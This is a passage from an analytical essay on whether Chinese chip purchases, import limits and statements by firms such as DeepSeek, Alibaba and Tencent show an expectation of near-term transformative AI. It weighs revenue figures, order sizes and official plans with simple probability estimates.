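Most of the chips probably still belonged to Nvidia. On 17 November Kress told investors that licensed sales of Hopper chips such as the H200 to China had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. If Chinese companies had bought all 600,000, Nvidia's revenue from them would have been around $18 billion. The estimate also fits Reuters' account of the mainland, since eight companies with 10,000 chips each would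 have 80,000 in total.

| What the figure counts | H200 chips | Reported in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licences, if ten companies each had the highest reported allowance | Up to 1 million | August | Tom's Hardware |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November | AsiaOne |
| Total that Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July | The Straits Times |
| Chips sold from late July to late October, estimated from revenue | About 80,000 | November | Caixin |
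| First deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | About 20,000 | August | Tom's Hardware |

If Nvidia owned the H200s held in Hong Kong, they were unsold stock rather than a Chinese stockpile. In 2025, the companies that bought H20s early paid to hold them and bore the risk that they would lose value. In 2026, Nvidia would have borne that cost (h in the decision rule), so the number of chips would reflect how many Nvidia hoped to sell, not what Chinese companies would pay to keep chips in reserve.

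Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing wanted each buyer to keep most of its H200 allowance off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 H200s would need about 840 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

On the same call, Kress announced Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. After that, a policy change in Beijing would not have been enough to bring in the chips that Nvidia still owned. Nvidia could afford the decision, since the Chinese sales made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*. Unlike the H20, the H200 also has a market outside China.

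### Orders for millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards

Chinese companies also placed large orders for a weaker Nvidia product. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, for a total list price of over $35 billion. All Chinese customers together had ordered more than 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's version of the story, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The 5500 is a workstation card and among the most powerful Nvidia products that American rules still let Chinese companies buy freely.

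Nvidia can fill only a fraction of these orders. One source told Reuters that partners might receive 5 to 10% of what they ordered. Another said that Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, Bloomberg later put the Chinese orders at $70 billion and expected Nvidia to deliver tens of thousands of cards, or about 1%, over the next few months. The $35 billion is the list price of cards that Nvidia mostly hasn't made, though Tom's Hardware describes it as money already spent.

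If Nvidia delivers 5 to 10% of 6 million cards, Chinese customers will receive 300,000 to 600,000, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. They imported almost $18 billion of H20s in about a year before the 2025 ban.

The order total is also a poor measure of how many cards the companies wanted. A company that needs 100,000 cards but expects to get only a tenth of its order has to ask for a million. If the three large buyers all reasoned this way, their order for 3 million cards would represent a need for 300,000, worth about $3.4 billion. Some of the orders may have come before Nvidia's warning, when the companies had less reason to inflate them. Their true demand lies between $3.4 billion and $35 billion, and the reports don't contain enough information to narrow the range. The $70 billion total exceeds the nearly $50 billion at which Nvidia had valued China's future accelerator market the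 year before, which suggests that the orders were at least somewhat inflated.

The orders are still a striking change from 2025, when most companies had little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D. The 5500 costs about 60% more, yet product specifications put the two cards at about the same performance, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. The new demand must therefore be due more to a change in the buyers' situation than to the product. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) cites two Reuters sources who said that the companies had hoped in 2025 that Washington would soon allow better chips, and that this hope faded while computing power stayed scarce.

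This history is evidence against pure stockpiling. By September 2025 Washington had already banned the H20 once and could have banned the 6000D next. A company mainly building a reserve should have bought the 6000D while it could, but the large companies turned it down and waited for something better. A year later they wanted a similar card at a higher price because they were short of computing power, and the price of H200 servers on the unofficial market had roughly tripled.

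The delivery dates also differ from those of the H20 rush in early 2025, when the three companies wanted a year's supply within a few months. Nvidia expects to begin commercial deliveries of the 5500 only in the first quarter of 2027, and the order reports include no deadline that the buyers were trying to beat. Three sources said the companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, which fits a business with a growing number of users.

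The orders were probably also partly a hedge. The companies could not rely on either government to keep letting H200s through, and an order placed in 2026 secured a place in the queue for 2027. The best explanation for the orders is ordinary demand during a shortage, increased by rationing and by the wish for an alternative if H200s became unavailable. A belief in near-term transformative AI would also have led the companies to order whatever they could get, but it isn't needed to explain the orders.

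Chinese officials had asked companies to use domestic processors for inference, but the companies ordered millions of American cards for that purpose. Thirteen months earlier, the internet regulator had made companies cancel orders for a nearly identical card, so the buyers were betting that it would not do so again.

### Whether refused imports reveal what Beijing expects

The Chinese government kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington allowed, which could be read as a sign that Chinese leaders don't expect transformative AI soon. On this reading, if they expected it within a few years, they would want as much computing power as possible at once and would admit every H200 they could get.

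China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory around the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. The H200s in Hong Kong would have added a third to that. They are also good at training, the task for which Chinese companies have found domestic chips least satisfactory.

But a government deciding whether to admit one more imported chip also has to consider the damage it expects from the import, whether to domestic chipmakers, to national security or to its position in negotiations. It should admit the chip when the benefit of the added computing power exceeds that damage. A refusal shows that the benefit is smaller than the expected damage, but the benefit could still be large. Expecting transformative AI soon raises the benefit, and it may raise the expected damage as well, since a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power has more reason to worry about getting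 its hardware from a rival.

The dispute is about how likely a government that expected transformative AI soon would have been to refuse the chips anyway, which determines how much an observer should learn from the refusal. Suppose such a government would hold back most of the chips with 20% probability, and a government without that expectation would do so with 60% probability. An observer who began with a 30% probability that Beijing expected transformative AI soon should then lower it to about 13%. If the 20% figure should be 40%, because such a government would have other good reasons to refuse, the observer should lower it only to 22%.

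Beijing may expect transformative AI in the late 2030s and care more about having a strong domestic chip industry by then than about H200s, which will be obsolete. The division between training and inference suits this aim because it reserves a large market for Chinese chips while letting the leading AI companies keep improving their models. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the July opening was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese designers caught up, Feng reported.

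If this reply is right, Beijing doesn't expect transformative AI soon but may still expect it eventually. The reply is weakened, however, by the fact that imported H200s take few sales from Chinese chipmakers today. During a shortage these companies can sell nearly everything they make, and Huawei's output depends more on memory supply than on demand. The harm to them would come later, through software, because engineers who train their models on Nvidia's chips keep writing programs for Nvidia's tools, and Huawei has to persuade them to switch.

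Reuters attributes the import limits to concern about relying on American technology. Beijing has good grounds for this concern, since Washington stopped the H20 in April 2025 without public notice and Nvidia itself stopped the H200 in November 2026. A government that expects advanced AI soon could share it.

Yet chips already running in Chinese data centres would keep working if the supplier stopped deliveries. The fear of a cut-off could just as well have led Beijing to bring in all 600,000 chips while it could, as the internet companies tried to do with the H20. That fear is a reason to refuse them only if a large stock of H200s would delay the move to Chinese chips. Such a delay is plausible, since the Hong Kong stock equals about two thirds of the computing speed that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. The case for refusing a single large delivery is weaker if the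 move is gradual.

Beijing has said that American-made chips could pose a cybersecurity risk. A government that feared hidden ways to spy through the chips or disable them would be careful with them even if it expected transformative AI soon, and perhaps especially then. This could explain why officials preferred that companies use H200s for training, since a training cluster is easier to isolate from outside networks than a service that answers millions of users. Security fears explain the total number of H200s less well, because officials probably would not have let the country's largest internet companies install tens of thousands of them if they thought the danger was grave.

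The United States allowed H200 sales to China after trade negotiations between the two countries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that Trump had made export controls a bargaining chip. Accepting the H200s eagerly would have confirmed that they were a valuable concession. By holding back, Beijing could hope for something better, such as the memory it had asked for in 2025 or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. After the regulator's order against the 6000D, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the two countries had "larger agendas to work out", according to *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases*.

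A short refusal is easier to explain as bargaining than a long one. Eleven months passed between Trump's permission and Reuters' report from Hong Kong, and world computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Six hundred thousand H200s would have been about 3% of the world's total at the start of that period and about 1% at the end. A government that expected transformative AI in two or three years would have given up much of that time by waiting.

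Beijing may also have thought that keeping chips off the mainland would sacrifice little computing power. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were already using about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, and the import limits did not affect those. Until Washington moved to restrict remote access in November 2026, this foreign capacity made it easier for any government to refuse the chips, including one that expected advanced AI soon.

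The internet regulator issued the 2025 order, the planning agency approved H200 purchases one at a time, and the industry ministry has its own interest in domestic chipmakers. Disagreement between these agencies would also produce a slow series of small approvals, but the replies above all treat the government as a single actor with one plan.

Soaring demand for AI chips helped persuade the Chinese authorities to relax their limits in July after a long refusal, according to The Information's sources, and they did so for training first. This shows that officials cared about keeping Chinese models competitive and would accept some dependence on US chips to do so. It also suggests that they wanted to limit that dependence, because they were considering fewer than 200,000 chips when Washington was prepared to license several times as many.

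The same argument gives an equally doubtful result when applied to Washington. By its logic, a US government that expected transformative AI within a few years should have refused to sell a rival hundreds of thousands of good training chips in return for a quarter of the sale price, yet the official in charge of export controls was speeding up approvals. Officials also had to consider trade talks, revenue and Nvidia's market share, so few observers would conclude from this alone that nobody in the US government expects such AI soon.

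## What Chinese buyers and officials said the chips were for

Chinese companies and officials have sometimes explained why they wanted chips. Their explanations are a useful check on what the purchases seem to show, but executives are usually trying to persuade investors or customers, and officials know that the US government is listening.

### High-Flyer's A100s

The clearest case of a buyer with an early interest in AGI is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with computer models and later founded DeepSeek. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the fund spent about 200 million yuan in 2019 on its first large cluster, Firefly I, which had 1,100 chips. In 2021 it invested 1 billion yuan in Firefly II, which had about 10,000 A100s. Those A100s amount to about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of the computing speed of the H20s that China later imported.

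Press reports give different dates for when the buying began. One Fortune article (2025) dates it from 2019, and another, citing the Financial Times, from 2021. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 于 that its holdings had grown from one chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Both dates fit his account, since the fund reached its first thousand chips in 2019 and began buying thousands at a time in 2021.

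High-Flyer probably bought its A100s to use them, and the later ban made them valuable for a reason it had not planned on. Liang's interviewer asked why he had had the foresight to stockpile, and UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* also calls the A100s a stockpile. But in 2021 there was no public sign that Washington would restrict accelerators. The United States had already sanctioned Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, so a cautious fund might have worried about its own supply, but Liang mentioned no such fear. Under the decision rule, a company that sees almost no chance of a ban or shortage should not buy chips before it needs them.

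Liang said that he built the clusters mainly out of curiosity about the limits of what AI could do. A few chips would have been enough for trading alone, he said, but researchers who finish a small experiment always want to run a larger one. He added that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had made it clear that progress would take a lot of computing power. The growth of his clusters is consistent with this, as High-Flyer took four years to go from 100 chips to 1,000 but only about two more to reach 10,000.

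One of Liang's business partners told the Financial Times that when they first met, Liang was already talking about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models. Liang could not explain its purpose beyond saying it would change the game, and the partner did not take him seriously.

High-Flyer's purchase meets the timing test for a belief in near-term transformative AI, because the fund bought heavily before any sign of export controls. If Liang is right that trading needed only a few chips, the purchase also meets the test of amount. But he gave this account in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when he was hiring researchers and had been talking to possible funders. A month earlier, High-Flyer had announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI". High-Flyer relies on machine learning, so it also had a business reason to build a cluster in 2021, and by 2023 it had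 a reason to make that decision sound visionary. The partner's account supports Liang's, but he gave it in 2025, when DeepSeek was already famous.

Someone can also buy 10,000 chips out of curiosity about whether AGI is near, without being confident that it is. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was going to "do AGI" and that language models were probably a necessary step towards it, but he described the idea that human-like intelligence could emerge from them as a conjecture he wanted to test.

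Liang also thought the chips were cheap to hold. When the interviewer suggested that they lost 20% of their value a year, or 200 million yuan for Firefly II, he replied that the loss was smaller because old Nvidia cards sold well second-hand. He put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware cost per year.

Liang said that believers in AI were more likely than speculators to buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts with cloud companies, a standard that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would all meet. But he said in the same interview that large companies rarely buy chips purely for research and that business demand usually drives their purchases.

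### DeepSeek's later chips

In a second interview in July 2024, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that money had never been a problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. A company with that disadvantage would want more chips whether it was building AGI or a better chatbot.

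ChinaTalk cites a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 such chips before then. The two figures may still be compatible, because Hopper includes the H20, and 50,000 H20s would be equivalent to only 7,500 H100s.

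DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang suspended a new funding round, partly out of frustration over online reports about his comments. This suggests the minutes are at least partly accurate, although details could be wrong.

If the minutes are genuine, they contain one of the most direct explanations any Chinese buyer has given for a purchase. Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang told the investors that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. So although Liang says he is pursuing AGI, he bought these chips for the sake of long-term supply, the motive that sceptics usually offer as the alternative to a belief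 in AGI.

In a transcript of the same meeting, translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang said that AGI would come gradually, though progress might speed up as AI helped with AI research. He also said that DeepSeek had to survive as a business and could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

Liang's investment in DeepSeek is better evidence of his beliefs than his statements. The company's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, and Zhang reports that Liang contributed 20 billion of it, the largest single amount. That month he had told investors that AGI research would come before commercialisation, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). The round valued the company at about 370 billion yuan before the new money, so an investor could put in 20 billion yuan for the profits alone, but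 an owner interested mainly in profit would be less likely to put research first.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is the other prominent Chinese buyer who talks openly about AGI. In February 2025 he said AGI was now the company's "primary objective", according to Fortune (2025). That month Reuters reported that Alibaba was increasing its H20 orders, and Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ChinaTalk notes that this was more than Alibaba's capital spending over the previous decade.

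Wu gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He said it would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities and that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Someone who believes this expects both transformative AI and profits from it, so a belief in AGI and a commercial motive partly overlap in Alibaba's case. In the decision rule, the saving from having a chip (s) would include those future profits.

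Wu went further at Alibaba's annual conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. TechNode (2025) reports that he described three stages on the way to AI that surpasses people, or superintelligence: general intelligence, systems that act autonomously, and systems that improve themselves. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), written by an observer at the event, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea.

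The speech was also in large part a pitch for Alibaba's cloud services. Wu runs the cloud unit as well as the whole company. He predicted that only five or six global cloud platforms would survive, and he wanted Alibaba's to be "the world's leading full-stack AI service provider" (Zhang, 2025). He also said that customers' use of AI models was doubling every two to three months (Geopolitechs, *Alibaba CEO*, 2025). If so, Alibaba needed many more chips just to serve them.

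Alibaba's spending plans are smaller than the speech might suggest. Wu expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% growth a year. The 380 billion yuan comes to roughly $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital investment in 2024. The budget suggests that Alibaba was not staking everything on superintelligence arriving in the next few years. It doesn't prove that Wu was insincere, because Alibaba is a smaller company than Amazon and can't buy the best chips.

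Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described a more ordinary use for the chips. He said in early 2026 that meeting daily demand took up "the vast majority of our compute". But American companies were putting huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation of models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Lin had a reason to complain, since researchers compete with the cloud business for chips. Still, whatever Alibaba's chief executive hopes to build, Lin's remark is consistent with the company buying chips mainly to serve customers.

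On an earnings call in May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had a strong stockpile of chips. He said it would use them first for work that brings in money immediately, such as advertising and content recommendations, and second for training language models. Recommendation systems, which choose the videos and articles each user sees, also run on AI chips and existed long before chatbots. A company that expected transformative AI within a few years would probably have put training first.

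ByteDance is privately owned and holds no public earnings calls, so less is known about what it tells investors. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that ByteDance and Tencent both planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Tencent's plan is compatible with Lau's order of priorities, because Lau was talking about which work would get chips first, while the plan concerned which chips suited which work. A company can run its advertising on older or weaker chips and save the best ones for models.

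### State plans for computing power

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's targets are for the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. One of the plan's 14 main items covers computing power. In it the State Council promises support for new AI chips and the software that runs on them, faster progress on very large computing clusters, and computing power that is cheap, secure and available to everyone. It does not mention imported chips or general AI.

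The State Council wrote that AI should "drive revolutionary leaps for productive forces", and it wants China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes Xi Jinping telling a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI would lead a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation. Taken literally, this is close to expecting transformative AI within about ten years, through ordinary use in many industries. But Chinese planners use grand language about many technologies. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, they describe emerging technologies in general as "new quality productive forces".

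The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The plan refers once to general AI, which two specialists in the same forum translated differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that the government would "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translated the phrase as exploring pathways toward "general-purpose AI".

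The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many purposes, according to a translator's note to Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained it as the opposite of AI specialised for one task. ChinaTalk reports that when the industry ministry funded projects under the same heading, it aimed for data centres with 1,024 accelerators by 2025. High-Flyer's first cluster had more accelerators than that.

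Costigan also compared the five-year plan with the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year and does not mention general AI. She concluded that officials treat general AI as a longer-term goal and want companies to find practical uses for AI in the meantime.

Officials write much more about chips than about AGI, and they focus mainly on making chips in China. Chorzempa reads the five-year plan as an effort to develop "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI that don't depend on the United States. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China emphasises the plan's measures for making fuller use of existing chips, such as sending jobs to data centres with spare capacity. She explains that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. Some of China's accelerators may therefore have gone to officials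 who were trying to meet a target and had no particular expectations about AI.

Subsidies also affect what companies buy. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that some data centres using Chinese AI chips pay up to 50% less for electricity. A company that buys Huawei's accelerators under these conditions may simply be choosing the cheaper option.

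### The dispute over a race to AGI

American politicians often describe China as a competitor in a race. In a Brookings programme from June 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". His remark is about the stakes for America and is not evidence of why Chinese companies buy chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a more specific argument about the $16 billion of H20 orders in April 2025. It said the H20 can also help create frontier models, because training now relies partly on inference. IFP pointed out that a US rule bars supplying such chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. It calculated that buyers would have to spread the 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres, with no more than about 2,700 in each, to avoid breaking the rule. It thought this unlikely, because companies gain so much from putting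 AI chips together.

IFP argues from what the chips would allow Chinese companies to do. That gives an American official good reason to worry about the sale whatever the buyers intend, but it is weak evidence of their intent, because a company that wants a better shopping assistant also trains large models and prefers big data centres.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing uses everyday AI to build support for AGI research, which comes closer to a claim about motive. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer adds that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get enough chips. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but they ended up scattered across many smaller ones. The sceptic argues that if anyone with money had been sure AGI was close, they would have brought the chips together.

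This is one of the better arguments against a race, because it rests on what companies did with their chips. It is weaker if they were not free to concentrate them. The supercomputer rule that IFP cites gave H20 buyers a legal reason to keep clusters small, or at least to keep quiet about large ones. The chips also belonged to competing companies, which could not simply take each other's stock. The sceptic's argument is stronger as evidence that the Chinese government was not racing, since it could have ordered or paid for a shared cluster and apparently did not.

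Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that most Chinese AI companies are competing on efficiency, how many people use their models, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. He names Liang and Wu as exceptions. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS similarly describes the government's plans as a bet on self-reliance and on spreading AI through the economy. The Wire China also concludes that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI.

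Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to export controls and smaller budgets, which complicates his conclusion. A company that can't buy enough chips to compete for AGI has good reason to talk about efficiency instead, even if its leaders would have preferred to compete. Its stated goals then reflect its circumstances as well as its beliefs. *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a column in The Daily Star, adds a political constraint. Beijing has warned against "disorderly competition" in AI, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which went through a long regulatory crackdown, are likely to obey.

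The title of Marcus's essay *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?* suggests another possibility, that officials expect AGI but doubt that ever larger numbers of chips will produce it. The State Council's AI Plus plan supports several technical paths, and ChinaTalk's believer says some local governments are exploring AI modelled on the brain. Officials with this view could expect AI to transform the world and still see little reason to stockpile accelerators.

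ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic in the debate had the stronger case, especially about the government, because it found no clear evidence that senior officials thought AGI was likely within years rather than decades. Neither the debate nor the official plans rule out a belief that AGI will take longer.

### How far to trust the statements

After ChatGPT, public talk of AGI became weak evidence that the speaker expected it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai with jokes about the hype, and she treats the term in that setting as a business buzzword. Suppose a chief executive who expects transformative AI soon has an 80% chance of naming AGI as a goal, and one who doesn't has a 40% chance because it helps to sell cloud services. If an observer initially saw a 10% chance that an executive expected transformative AI soon, hearing that executive name AGI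 as a goal should raise the estimate only to about 18%.

Companies can also have reasons to play down their ambitions. Tencent's shareholders want to know when spending on chips will pay off, so Lau had an incentive to mention advertising first. Liang needed investors who would accept years of research, so he had an incentive to emphasize his ambitions. A statement is weaker evidence when the audience wants to hear it than when the audience does not.

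In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses such remarks as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. That objection is weaker for the AI Plus plan and the five-year plan, which ministries and provinces use to decide what to fund. Neither plan includes AGI as a goal, and at least one probably would if Beijing wanted the whole bureaucracy to pursue it. A small secret programme, however, would not need to appear in either.

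Remarks not meant for publication avoid some of these problems. In the leaked minutes, Liang described the same goal to investors as he had to journalists in 2023 and 2024, which is some evidence that he was sincere. His comment about noncompliant chips is more credible because it exposed DeepSeek to legal risk, though it also reassured investors that the company would not run out of hardware.
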